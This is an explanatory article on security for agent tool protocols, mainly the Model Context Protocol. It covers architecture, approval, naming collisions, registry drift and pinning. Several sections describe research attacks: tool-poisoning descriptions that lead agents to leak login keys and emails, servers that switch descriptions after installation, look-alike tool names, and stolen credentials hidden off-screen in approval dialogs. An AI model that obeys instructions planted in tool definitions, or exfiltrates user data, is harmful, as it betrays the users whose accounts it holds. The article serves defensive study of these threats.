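# Common security practices for agent tool protocols, and whether their adoption can keep pace with AI capabilities

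## What is an agent tool protocol?

An agent tool protocol is a shared set of message formats and rules that an AI application uses to find and use outside programs. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps inside such an application. The outside programs are its tools, which let it search a database, edit a file, send an email or make a payment. The most widely used agent tool protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024.

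A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Its knowledge comes from training data that stops at some date. It has no built-in way to look things up or act on a request, as Schlapbach (2026) points out in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*. The software around the model provides both abilities. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, that software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that plans a trip abroad from a prompt of a few words. The assistant uses tools to gather the information it needs to find the nearest international airport, retrieve the visa requirements, recommend flights and compile an itinerary.

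Developers used to write the link between each application and each tool by hand. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes a second phase, in which companies such as OpenAI offered plug-in systems with a standard format that tied developers to one company's models. A shared protocol can reduce the number of integrations developers have to write. In Schlapbach's example, three applications and three tools need 3 × 3 = 9 custom integrations, but only 3 + 3 = 6 implementations if they all follow one protocol, because each implements it once. With 20 applications and 500 tools, developers would need 10,000 custom links or 520 implementations of a shared protocol.

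A shared protocol also lets users connect an application to tools made by people its developer has never heard of. When developers write a custom integration, they have at least chosen the program it connects to.

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* announced support in Anthropic's desktop application for tools running on the user's machine, along with ready-made connections to Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, and Google said in April that it would too. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. By May 2026 the NSA was calling it the de facto standard.

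Other protocols connect agents to one another. The best known is Agent-to-Agent (A2A), which lets one agent hand a task to another. Gaire and colleagues describe A2A and MCP as complementary, with A2A as the upper layer and MCP as the layer that runs the tools. Most published evidence on the security of agent protocols concerns MCP.

### Hosts, clients, servers and registries

The host is the application that a person uses. It runs the model or accesses one over a network, and it forwards the model's tool calls. The server is the program that offers the tools. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that holds the connection to that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of Visual Studio Code, a code editor that acts as a host and creates a second client when it connects to a second server. Servers can also offer documents and reusable prompts,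 but an agent acts through tools.

"Server" here means the program, wherever it runs. A local server runs on the user's own machine. The host usually starts it as an ordinary process, so unless someone confines it, it can open any file the user can, and a bad one threatens the machine directly. A remote server runs on somebody else's computers and typically serves many clients at once over the web. The host connects to it with a credential, which the documentation recommends obtaining through OAuth, a web standard that lets a user authorize one program to act on an account held by another without sharing a password. A bad remote server threatens whatever data and accounts the user has opened to it.

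The design gives the host most of the responsibility. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces security policy, obtains the user's consent and keeps the full conversation. A server should receive only the information it needs and have no view of the other servers. One stated aim is to make servers extremely easy to build, which helps explain why there are so many and why their quality varies.

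Users and hosts can find servers through a registry, a public catalogue. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project opened an official one as a preview in September 2025. Server developers write their own entries, each containing a name, a pointer to the program and instructions for starting it. The program itself is kept elsewhere, for example on npm, a public store of JavaScript packages. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, which establishes who published the entry. The registry leaves code scanning to the package stores and to the marketplaces that build on its data. Many hosts also let users add a server without a registry, by typing a web address or start-up command into the settings.

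### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user has a chat application and wants it to manage a calendar, and that the calendar company runs a remote MCP server. The user adds the server to the application and signs in with the calendar company. The application receives a token, a string of characters that stands for the user's permission, and its client attaches that token to later requests. (Authorization is optional in MCP, and the NSA found that many implementations have no authentication at all.)

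The client then asks the server for its list of tools. The server replies with one definition for each tool, such as this one:

```json
{
  "name": "cancel_event",
  "description": "Cancels one calendar event and emails its guests. Look up the event ID first.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "event_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["event_id"]
  },
  "annotations": { "destructiveHint": true }
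}
```

The server's developer wrote all of it. The input schema defines the form of a valid call, which here takes a single piece of text called `event_id`. The annotation is the developer's own label for the tool's behaviour. MCP has four such labels, which cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside a closed domain. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) calls all four hints in a post on annotations. If a developer leaves them out, a client should assume the worst on all four, though the project concedes that clients differ in how strictly they do this.

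The host gathers the definitions from all connected servers and passes them to the model with the conversation. Some hosts with many servers load definitions only as the model needs them.

Now the user types a request to clear Thursday afternoon. The model selects a tool, perhaps first one that lists events and then `cancel_event`, and produces the name and the arguments. The host turns this output into a message for the server:

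```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "cancel_event",
    "arguments": { "event_id": "ev_4821" }
  }
}
```

(A real message under the July 2026 version of MCP also includes the protocol version and a list of the client's features.) The user asked for an outcome, and the model chose this tool and this event. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls this arrangement "model-controlled".

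Before sending the message, the host can ask the user to approve the call. This approval step is the user's one chance to see that the model has picked the wrong meeting. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that the host show the inputs first. It uses "should" for both, rather than the "must" that marks a requirement in specifications of this kind. In practice, the host's maker decides when to ask for approval.

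If the call goes ahead, the client sends it with the user's token. The server checks the token, cancels the event and emails the guests. The calendar records the cancellation as the user's own act, even if the model made a mistake. If the server needs more detail, it can instead reply with a question for the user, a feature known in MCP as elicitation.

Finally, the server returns a result, and the host adds it to the model's input. Some of that text may come from third parties. For example, a list of Thursday's events includes titles and notes, which can be written by anyone who can send the user an invitation. The model reads them and then produces either an answer or another tool call.

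MCP governs only part of this sequence. It specifies the messages between client and server, but according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, each application decides how to use its model and what to include in the model's input. The host presents tools to the model, handles approval and processes results. MCP's developers can recommend practices for these steps but cannot enforce them.

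### Why a description can act as an instruction

A language model receives the tool definition as input alongside the user's request, whereas a conventional program does not process the manual of the software it calls. The sentence "Look up the event ID first" in the example above is there to change what the model does. Developers are supposed to write such sentences, because a good description covers when to use a tool as well as what it does. A host therefore cannot protect itself by deleting everything in a description that looks like an instruction.

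The problem extends beyond tool descriptions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) notes that language models have no inherent division between instructions and data, and that the usual defences, such as marking for the model which text is data, try to add one. Prompt injection exploits this lack of division. An attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a calendar invitation, and the model follows it as though the user had asked.

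Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool definition. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025) by the security company Invariant Labs, which built a tool presented as a way to add two numbers. The tool's description instructed the model to first read the user's private login keys and pass them along in an extra input field. The coding application Cursor did so. It asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog hid the field's contents. In a second test, the poisoned description contained instructions about a different server's email tool, and the agent sent the user's emails to the attacker although the user had named another recipient. The attacker's tool did not have to run, because its description was already in the model's input. Invariant Labs built these tools itself and tried them on one host, so the tests show that the attack is possible but not how often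 real attackers use it.

Both attacks produce a confused deputy, the computer security term for a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, at a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory, which also held the billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler had no way to specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's for each task.

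An agent with a calendar token, a mail account and access to local files is in the same position as the compiler, except that an attacker can also redirect it in plain English. Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, made the same connection for MCP in April 2025, and the NCSC suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". On that view, no input filter can fully solve the problem, and security depends heavily on what the agent is authorized to do.

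### Naming, permissions and monitoring

Common security practices for tool protocols fall under these three headings.

Naming concerns whether a name reliably identifies one tool from one known publisher, and whether that tool is still the one the user accepted. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), tool names should be unique within a server but can repeat across servers, so two servers may both offer a tool called `search`. MCP's rules include a warning to clients against telling these tools apart by the names the servers give themselves, which may also be the same.

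Permissions cover two separate decisions, authorization and approval. Authorization determines which accounts and data a caller may access, and usually happens once, when the user connects a server. Approval allows a particular call when the model requests it. In the calendar example, the token allowed the agent to cancel any event in the calendar, and the approval step decided whether it could cancel this one.

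Monitoring means recording tool calls and checking the records to detect misuse and reconstruct it afterwards. The specification recommends that clients log tool use for audits. The NSA reported in May 2026 that many implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational details.

Whether such practices can keep pace with AI depends on ecosystem maturity and capability growth. Ecosystem maturity is the share of deployed hosts, servers and registries that follow agreed security practices by default. A new rule in the specification raises that share only once people install software that has the rule switched on by default. Capability growth is the increase in what agents can do. It comes from models that score higher on tests of ability and from the tools that people give agents and that agents use. For example, an unchanged model becomes a more capable agent when its user connects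 it to a bank account.

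## Why might tool protocols need common security practices?

The argument for common practices rests on four premises, and the evidence for them is uneven. Different organisations build the hosts, servers and registries, and none of them sees a whole tool call. Each can therefore rely on a safeguard it assumes another provides, when nobody does. Users have trouble noticing the gap because products use different words for the same permission. And when a server's operator is careless, some of the harm falls on people who never chose to use that server.

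### Gaps between hosts and servers

MCP is designed to keep the conversation from servers, so the calendar server has no way to determine whether the user asked for a cancellation or text planted in an invitation led the model to request it. The host has the conversation but cannot inspect what a remote server does with the request. The registry has only the entry that the developer submitted. The host has the most information of the three, and a company that builds both host and server can inspect both.

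Mixed set-ups are common, though. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 agents, found that 20 supported MCP, including 12 of the 13 built for businesses. It also found that individual developers often control only some of an agent's inputs and processes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes protocols such as MCP as the layer that deployments across organisations are coming to depend on. It warns that agent providers may not converge on common standards, or may not follow them.

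Local servers show how a safeguard can be left out. MCP's official software kits, which developers use to build hosts and servers, do not protect a host from a malicious local server, or the server from its host. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* leaves isolation to whoever wants to run a local server with reduced privileges. That may be a user who has just pasted a start-up command into a settings page. Gaire and colleagues describe a wider pattern of vendors leaving such hardening to integrators or end users.

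Tool definitions have a similar gap, because the MCP specification does not require a host to check the ones it receives. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried four tool-poisoning attacks on seven hosts. Five of the hosts did not inspect a definition's text before passing it to the model. Outcomes differed even among the six hosts that ran the same model, so the host's design mattered as well as the model's. The sample is small and the researchers supplied the malicious servers, but the hosts were major products.

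A user's approval of a server may also not cover what the server does later. According to the NSA, a server that the user already trusts can often change what it does or which data it accesses without a new request for consent.

The claim that users cannot compare products has weaker support. Gaire and colleagues cite an analyst's warning that people use "MCP server" for both local programs and remote services, and so misjudge what each can access. Two products may both advertise MCP server support even though one runs strangers' code on the user's laptop and the other only connects to websites. The AI Agent Index found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of its 30 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. A shared vocabulary would not by itself make this information available.

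### Costs that fall on other people

Researchers have demonstrated an attack on an agent connected to two servers, a trusted one for WhatsApp messages and a malicious one. According to the NSA, the malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent to expose the user's messages. The malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and switched it after the second use. The WhatsApp server worked correctly, and the people who had written to the user had installed nothing.

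Economists call a cost imposed on outsiders an externality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent misled by a vendor's web page. The agent's orders affect a rival's revenue and the manufacturer's cash, and may put workers at risk if the product is critical to safety. Unlike a clerk who misreads the page and places one bad order, the agent repeats the mistake until somebody corrects the page or stops the agent.

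The party best placed to prevent such harm may have little reason to pay for prevention. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies keep the immediate savings from deploying unverified AI, while the security problems affect others or appear later. It proposes making deployers liable for the harm they can expect to cause. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) cites an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a case of one firm's agents imposing costs on another. None of these works measures how much of the damage from bad MCP servers falls on outsiders.

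Even if the share is large, courts could make careless companies pay, which is the main alternative to common practices. But a court has to establish who caused the harm, and in the purchasing example the vendor's page, the model and the company that let the agent order unsupervised all contributed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore treats a record of the agent's decisions and actions as a precondition for any liability rule, so this alternative would also need a common practice for monitoring.

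### Has MCP outgrown its security model?

In May 2026 the NSA wrote that MCP's "rapid proliferation has outpaced the development of its security model". It compared MCP with early web protocols, whose flexible and incomplete designs left implementers to work out how to use them safely. The agency supports the claim with examples from deployed products and researchers' demonstrations, but it did not measure how fast either the protocol or its security developed.

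Academic research on agents in general supports the same conclusion. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared deployed agents with a list of mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Agents had gained the functions of an operating system within about three years, but they lacked more than half of the listed mechanisms, and most of the missing ones were protections.

MCP's maintainers have been working on the problem. At an April 2026 discussion, Nick Cooper of OpenAI called security and authentication one of the most actively changing parts of the specification, according to the *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses MCP. Cooper's remark is compatible with the NSA's claim, because a specification can change quickly and still lag behind the software people have already installed.

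### Three meanings of "standard"

Arguments about whether MCP needs security standards often run together an interoperability rule, a recommended practice and a tested requirement.

An interoperability rule specifies what programs must do to work together. For example, every MCP request has had to include its protocol version since July 2026. A program that breaks such a rule tends to fail when it connects to other programs, so its developer finds out about the problem.

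A recommended practice is advice on building or running software well. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), covers twelve categories of threat and ways to reduce them. MCP's developers publish their own advice in *Security Best Practices*. Software that doesn't follow this advice still works, and may seem more convenient because it interrupts the user less.

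A tested requirement has a pass-or-fail check and a consequence for failing. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), a proposed change to the MCP standard now needs a matching test in the project's conformance suite before it can become final. In autumn 2026, the MCP Protocol Blog reported that the official software kit for the Ruby programming language had passed every test. The suite checks whether software follows the protocol, so a perfect score does not mean that a host built with the kit asks for permission before deleting a file.

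### The case against common practices

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the "must" is in lower case, and the specification gives the word its binding sense only in capitals. The same page states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." A host that asks the user for approval and a host that never asks can send the server identical messages, so the server cannot tell them apart.

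This is a good reason to expect little from message formats. A tester can still test the host itself by connecting a harmless server, requesting a deletion and watching what appears on the screen.

The maintainers also worry about setting rules too early. Model Context Protocol's *Design Principles* argues that adding a feature to a widely used protocol is easy but removing one is "nearly impossible", so refusing a feature today keeps open the option of adding it later. The maintainers want to standardise only patterns that have already proved useful. They also point out that models improve faster than protocols, so a rule that compensates for a model's weakness may remain after models no longer need it.

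MCP's history gives them some support. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of the opening handshake and of the sessions that linked one request to the next, both basic parts of the earlier design. Another early choice, to have local and remote servers exchange messages in different ways, still causes problems. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap, each new feature built on web technology needs a second design or does not work locally.

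Still, the maintainers removed the handshake and the sessions, and they now have a procedure for retiring features with at least twelve months' notice. Waiting also lets developers build many servers around whatever habits are current. Huang and colleagues report that one marketplace listed more than 18,000 MCP servers about a year after the protocol's release. The point about improving models also doesn't apply to every safeguard. Limiting which accounts a token can reach is useful even with a very capable model, because an attacker may mislead the model or its user may give it a bad instruction.

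A more practical objection is that companies can already protect themselves. The NSA criticises MCP, but it advises that organisations can carry out most of its recommendations with ordinary tools such as proxies, firewalls and sandboxes (restricted environments for running programs). Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* details one such defence, a gateway that acts as a checkpoint in front of many servers. The gateway refuses a call whenever one of its own checks malfunctions, and it compares tool definitions with a saved copy to catch changes.

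A company with a security team has no reason to wait for a standard before doing this, but a person who adds a server at home has no such team. Private defences also depend on shared rules more than the objection implies. McLuckie (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, describes developers who connected a dozen servers to their coding agents before anyone responsible for company infrastructure could ask questions. McLuckie credits the July 2026 version of MCP with making central control practical. Requests to remote servers now carry the tool's name in a header, where a gateway can read it without opening the rest of the message. Each company can write its own policy because the protocol puts the name in the same place for all of them.

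Others fear that a checklist will become a substitute for security. Leon Staufer, a researcher quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, complains that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the language model and disclose little about the agent built on top. Staufer is criticising what developers choose to check rather than common practices themselves, but the worry applies to those practices too. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline, two of the hosts they tested, displayed every input in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. The researchers hid stolen credentials in the part out of view. Both products could truthfully tick "shows inputs before approval" on a checklist, but a test with a long malicious input would have caught the problem.

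Some developers would do without a tool protocol. Zechner (2025), in *What if you don't need MCP at all?*, argued that popular MCP servers try to cover every use, so they fill the model's input with long descriptions of tools the task does not need. They are also hard to extend, because a user must first understand someone else's code. The alternative is to let the agent type commands into a shell, the text interface through which programmers control a computer. Models have seen millions of such commands in training. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, reported that he had stopped using MCP with coding agents for much the same reason. Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, estimated that a GitHub server with 80 tools takes up about 55,000 word fragments of input before the agent does any work, though loading definitions only when needed cuts that to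 about 170.

Willison has since changed his mind because of security. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* (2026), he called a shell with internet access "fraught with risk" and found MCP tools "easier to audit and control". Malik and colleagues recommend the command line for one person's local work and MCP for calls that cross a trust boundary, such as those to a company database. They work for Microsoft, which helps maintain MCP. They also compare an unrestricted shell with a properly configured MCP server, and MCP's advantage would be smaller if the shell were confined or the server carelessly configured. Without MCP, an agent that types commands would still need limited credentials, approval for irreversible actions and a record of what it did, so those practices would have to apply to the shell.

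### What the argument supports

The argument supports an interoperability rule for naming. A host can use private labels to tell its own servers apart, but those labels don't identify the servers in a registry, a gateway or another company's logs. The NSA describes systems that automatically looked up tool names in public registries or local modules, which let attackers reuse a name and get their own code loaded. A tested requirement would be fairly simple to add. The test would connect a host to two servers that both offer a tool called `search` and check which one receives the call.

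Permissions need a mixture of interoperability rules, recommended practice and tested requirements. Authorization needs interoperability rules because the host that requests access and the server that enforces it must interpret a limit in the same way. The NSA gives the example of GitHub's MCP server. Users granted it blanket access to public and private repositories, so a compromised tool could copy private material into public view. How often a host should ask for approval is less settled. A programmer with a disposable copy of some code can tolerate more risk than a hospital clerk with patient records, and a fixed rule could easily be wrong for one of them. The lock-in objection is persuasive here, and recommended practice is enough. A few narrower points merit tested requirements. For example, an approval dialog must not hide part of what the host will send, and a host must ask for approval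 again when a tool's definition changes.

The argument from harm to outsiders applies most strongly to monitoring. A company has its own reasons to record attacks on itself, but much less reason to keep evidence that it harmed someone else. An interoperability rule can provide a shared identifier that lets an investigator match the host's record of a call with the server's, but someone still has to keep those records. The Agentic AI Foundation presents the trace context in the July 2026 version as a basis for such audits. For tools that spend money or change other people's data, the liability argument supports a tested requirement to keep records. For a tool that looks up the weather, a recommendation is enough, since a complete log of its calls would also show where its users have been.

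## How can a client know which tool it is calling?

Tool names can repeat across Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, so a host connected to several of them has to identify which server a name belongs to. It also has to detect when the tool behind a familiar name has changed.

### Two tools called send_email

Suppose a user connects a chat application to two mail servers, first one for a personal account and then one for work. Both offer a tool called `send_email`. The user asks the application to send a contract from the work account. Which account sends it depends on how the host combines the two lists of tools:

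| How the host names the tools | What the model sees | Which account sends the email |
|---|---|---|
| Bare names, first match wins | Two tools called `send_email` | Personal, whichever one the model picked |
| Bare names, later servers overwrite earlier ones | One tool called `send_email` | Work, but only because it loaded last |
| Prefix taken from each server's own stated name | Two tools called `mail_send_email`, if both servers use the name "mail" | Unclear |
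| Prefix that the host assigns and keeps unique | `personal_send_email` and `work_send_email` | The one the model picked |

A host-assigned prefix works only if the host also uses it to route the call. The tool is still named `send_email` on the work server, so the host has to look up `work_send_email` in its own list, find the matching connection, remove the prefix and send the call over that connection.

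Using two test servers, Li and Gao (2025) found in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* that Cursor added prefixes to tool names but did not look them up when calling a tool. Even when the model picked the right `send_email`, Cursor called whichever one came first in the user's configuration file. A malicious server listed first could have received mail meant for a trusted one. Cursor was the only one of four hosts with this fault, and its developers classified the report as a functional issue.

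None of the four hosts checked whether the tool the model named was still on the current list. After a user removed a server, the model sometimes named one of that server's tools from earlier in the conversation, and the host tried to call it.

Prefixes also don't help when one tool's description mentions another tool. Li and Gao found a mail server whose description included an instruction for the model to follow up with `mark_email_as_handled`. The developer who wrote that instruction could not know what prefix a host would add, or whether another server would offer a tool with the same name.

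### What the naming rules cover

The rules on tool names go back to SEP-986, Model Context Protocol's *Specify Format for Tool Names*, which proposed names of 1 to 64 characters and allowed forward slashes. The November 2025 version of MCP has a limit of 128 characters and doesn't allow slashes. Names are case-sensitive, so `send_email` and `Send_Email` can be two tools on one server. These rules are recommended rather than required. The official Python software kit includes a name check, which Model Context Protocol's *tool_name_validation* describes as returning a verdict and a list of warnings.

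The naming rules leave the host to resolve name collisions between servers, but it may have little room to add a prefix. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, one developer reported that OpenAI's interface had rejected a 66-character tool name because the limit was 64. Another pointed out that the interface doesn't accept dots, which MCP allows. Adding the prefix `work_` to a 60-character name would bring it to 65 characters, one over the limit. If the host then shortens long names, two of them can become identical again.

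The prefix also has to come from a trustworthy source. A server's own stated name is a poor choice because nobody verifies it. According to a glossary by the software company Zuplo, the July 2026 version of MCP advises developers not to base security decisions on that name.

The official registry's verified names, which have the form `namespace/name`, are more reliable. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports that 71.8% of the names begin with `io.github`, which the registry ties to a GitHub account. The rest use domains that the registry verifies through DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. Two unrelated publishers can both offer a server called `mail`, but their full names will differ.

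The host has to store the registry name with the connection and show it to the user, because the tool's name does not include it. A server that the user added by typing a web address may have no registry name. A verified namespace proves only who controls an account, which is little help in judging a publisher the user has never heard of.

An Internet-Draft by Morrison proposes a shared registry for tool names. Anyone can submit such a draft to the internet's main standards body. The risks listed in Morrison's draft include vendor-prefix squatting, in which someone claims a prefix that appears to belong to a company.

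Control of a name can also pass to someone else. Li and Gao collected data on 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025, before the official registry opened. Four of the six only listed links, nearly all to GitHub. When a user deletes a GitHub account, its name becomes available to others after 90 days. Among 1,379 dead links, 212 pointed to account names that anyone could register. Another 304 servers had links that worked only because GitHub redirected them from an old account name, which anyone could also claim. Whoever claimed one of these names could put a different server behind an unchanged listing. Li and Gao checked only that the names were available and reported no takeovers.

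Bharti looked for signs of something similar in the official registry, where names vanished and reappeared 778 times in three months. The entry had changed in only 43 of those cases, including 12 with a different description, so most were probably brief outages. The data don't show who owned each name, so they cannot rule out a takeover.

### Look-alike names

Even a perfect lookup fails if the model picks the wrong tool. Developers who publish MCP servers on npm often add "mcp" or "mcp-server" to the name of an existing product. If the real server is `package-mcp`, an attacker can publish `package-mcp-server`. Li and Gao found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in such additions, and in 80.6% of the groups, different developers maintained the packages. Many of these developers may have written rival servers for the same product, so the figure indicates the potential for confusion,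 not the number of attacks.

*MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether look-alike tools and servers can fool a host. Its 17 attacks were first published in August 2025, and the February 2026 version ran each one 15 times on Claude Desktop, Cursor and a host built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A malicious tool with almost the same name as a real one succeeded in every trial on all three hosts, as did a malicious server with a similar name. Two add-on defences lowered the success rate for look-alike tools to 40% and 67% on the OpenAI host, but it stayed at 100% on the other two.

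The perfect score may overstate the danger. Yang and colleagues also describe Cursor's choice between similar names as apparently random, which is hard to reconcile with 15 successes out of 15. They wrote the servers and the prompts themselves, and the models they named date from 2025.

Even a more capable model could be fooled, because an attacker can copy a tool's description as well as its name. If *k* impostors copy the definition exactly, a model that chooses by the definition picks the real tool with probability 1/(*k* + 1), or one time in nine with eight impostors. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that methods that choose by description performed near this level. The host needs other evidence, such as the publisher's verified namespace.

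### How often servers change under the same name

Drift is a change in what a server advertises, or in where its registry entry points, while its name stays the same. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured drift with a census of the official registry in August 2026. The registry held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. A record can contain a short description of the server, the packages to install and any remote address. The registry has no field for tool definitions, so nobody can tell from it whether `send_email` has gained a new input or new instructions for the model.

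Of these servers, 8,900 had published more than one version, and Kraishan compared each version with the next. About half (51.1%) had changed their description, packages or remote address at least once. Kraishan counts 40.6% as having changed silently, which means the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. This category includes a lot of harmless editing, since any change to a description counts, even a corrected typo. Rewritten descriptions alone affected 36.4% of the servers.

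More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) moved their remote address to a different hostname but kept their registry name. The protocol has no way to notify people who have already installed such a server. Kraishan does not claim that any of these moves was malicious and thinks most were routine migrations. But a developer who changes hosting company would produce the same record as an attacker who takes over the entry, so neither the registry nor the client can distinguish them.

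Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for eight classes of weakness, using 31 text patterns. Pattern matching produces many false alarms, so Kraishan hand-labelled 294 of the scanner's findings (42 from each of seven classes) and 120 files in which it had found nothing. Kraishan then corrected the results by multiplying the share of servers flagged for each weakness by the share of its labelled findings that were real. For example, the scanner flagged 1.06% of servers for command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker's input run as a command, but only 7 of the 42 labelled findings were real, so the corrected figure is 0.18%. For servers exposed without authentication, the most common serious weakness, the figure falls only from 9.6% to 6.8%. Overall, 11.1% of servers had at least one high-severity finding before correction and roughly 7.6% after it. One person did all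 the labelling, and 2 of the 120 unflagged files contained a real problem.

Servers that changed silently had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without. If 8% of the other servers had a finding, an odds ratio of 2.96 would put the share among silent changers at about 20%. Kraishan suggests that careless development may lead to both drift and weaknesses, so this result does not mean that one causes the other. The comparison also does not adjust for the amount of code, which strongly predicted findings elsewhere in the census. Silent drift is still a useful warning sign, because anyone can see it without reading the source code. GitHub stars, which users often take as a sign of quality, had almost no correlation with the number of findings.

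The scanner found no tool poisoning. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 0.03% of servers, but that limit applies only to overt instructions that match a pattern, such as telling the model to hide something from the user. The scanner also recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of 13,051 code repositories, so it actually covered fewer than 14,353 servers. The result fits with Li and Gao's earlier search of four registries, which found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, most of them demonstrations. Overt poisoning seems to be rare in public listings.

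Kraishan's figures can make the registry look more unstable than it is for a typical user. Bharti tracked the registry for 89 days, from April to July 2026, and found that 75.2% of the servers with enough observations never changed their entry. The 5% of servers that changed most often made 61% of all changes. Over a 30-day period, 11.9% of the servers present at the start changed something in their entry, and 3.3% changed their description. The two studies are compatible because Kraishan's percentages exclude the many servers that had published only one version.

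Bharti also shows how easily one can overestimate drift. About 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day. If those changes had been spread randomly across servers, 36% of servers would have changed within 30 days. The measured share was a third of that, because the same servers kept changing. New servers changed most. In the group that Bharti could follow throughout, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 by week ten. Similarly, Kraishan found that half of the servers that changed at all did so on the day they were first published. Many of those changes may be developers tidying up a new entry.

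Both studies overlook the separate definitions of each tool, which the model relies on. The registry description they examine is a blurb of at most 100 characters about the whole server. Tool definitions seem to change much more than these descriptions do. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the tools in early and recent versions of servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped 22.1%.

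### Tools that do something else

A tool's definition can also be wrong without having changed. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of tools with their code in 2,214 servers written in Python. Of the 19,200 tools extracted, 1,907 (9.9%) had a description that did not match the code, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

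They used a language model as the judge. They asked it in one prompt whether the description and code were consistent, asked in a second whether they were inconsistent, and used a third to settle any disagreement. Asking both ways helped because the model tended to confirm whatever the prompt suggested. The researchers then checked 400 results by hand, half of them flagged as mismatches and half judged consistent. Eight of the flagged tools were fine, and five of the tools judged consistent had a mismatch that the model had missed. At that rate, the model missed almost 400 mismatches among the roughly 15,000 tools it judged consistent. After correcting for both kinds of error, the true total is probably nearer 2,200 than 1,907.

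The most common problem, at 35% of cases, was a described feature that the code lacked. This usually just makes a task fail, but it is dangerous when the missing feature is a safeguard. One tool was described as requiring users to confirm each order on a currency exchange, but its code submitted orders directly. About a quarter of the cases involved undeclared side effects. For example, a tool for converting "local" PDF files uploaded them to an outside service. Shi and colleagues did not try to establish intent, and out-of-date documentation could explain many mismatches.

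### Pinning, signing and renewed consent

The simplest defence against drift is pinning, which ties the user's approval to the exact definition the user approved. The host can do this in four steps:

1. When the user approves a tool, the host puts the definition into a fixed format, so that differences in layout don't matter.
2. It computes a hash, a short string that in practice changes if any character of the definition changes.
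3. It stores the hash with the server's remote address or, for a local server, the exact version of the package.
4. Whenever it fetches the tool list again, it recomputes the hash. If the result differs, it keeps the new definition away from the model until someone has reviewed it.

The last step has to come before the model reads the definition, because a poisoned description can manipulate the model even if it never calls the tool. The host also has to check for changes itself, since servers don't have to report changes to their tools. The July 2026 version of MCP makes pinning easier. According to Model Context Protocol, tool lists no longer vary between connections, so a mismatch is more likely to be a real change.

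Pinning does not protect against a tool that was malicious when the user approved it. It also fixes only the text of a tool's definition, so the program behind it can still change. The operator of a remote server can replace the code at any time. A local server can change too, because many start-up commands automatically fetch the newest version of a package. Pinning the package version only partly prevents this. Chen and colleagues sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 servers for eleven weeks, with every version pinned, and 7 tools changed their responses. Three were weather tools with new content, and one recommended pages from documentation. The other three changed after a reinstallation, because their servers depended on another package and accepted a range of versions of it. None of the changes appeared malicious.

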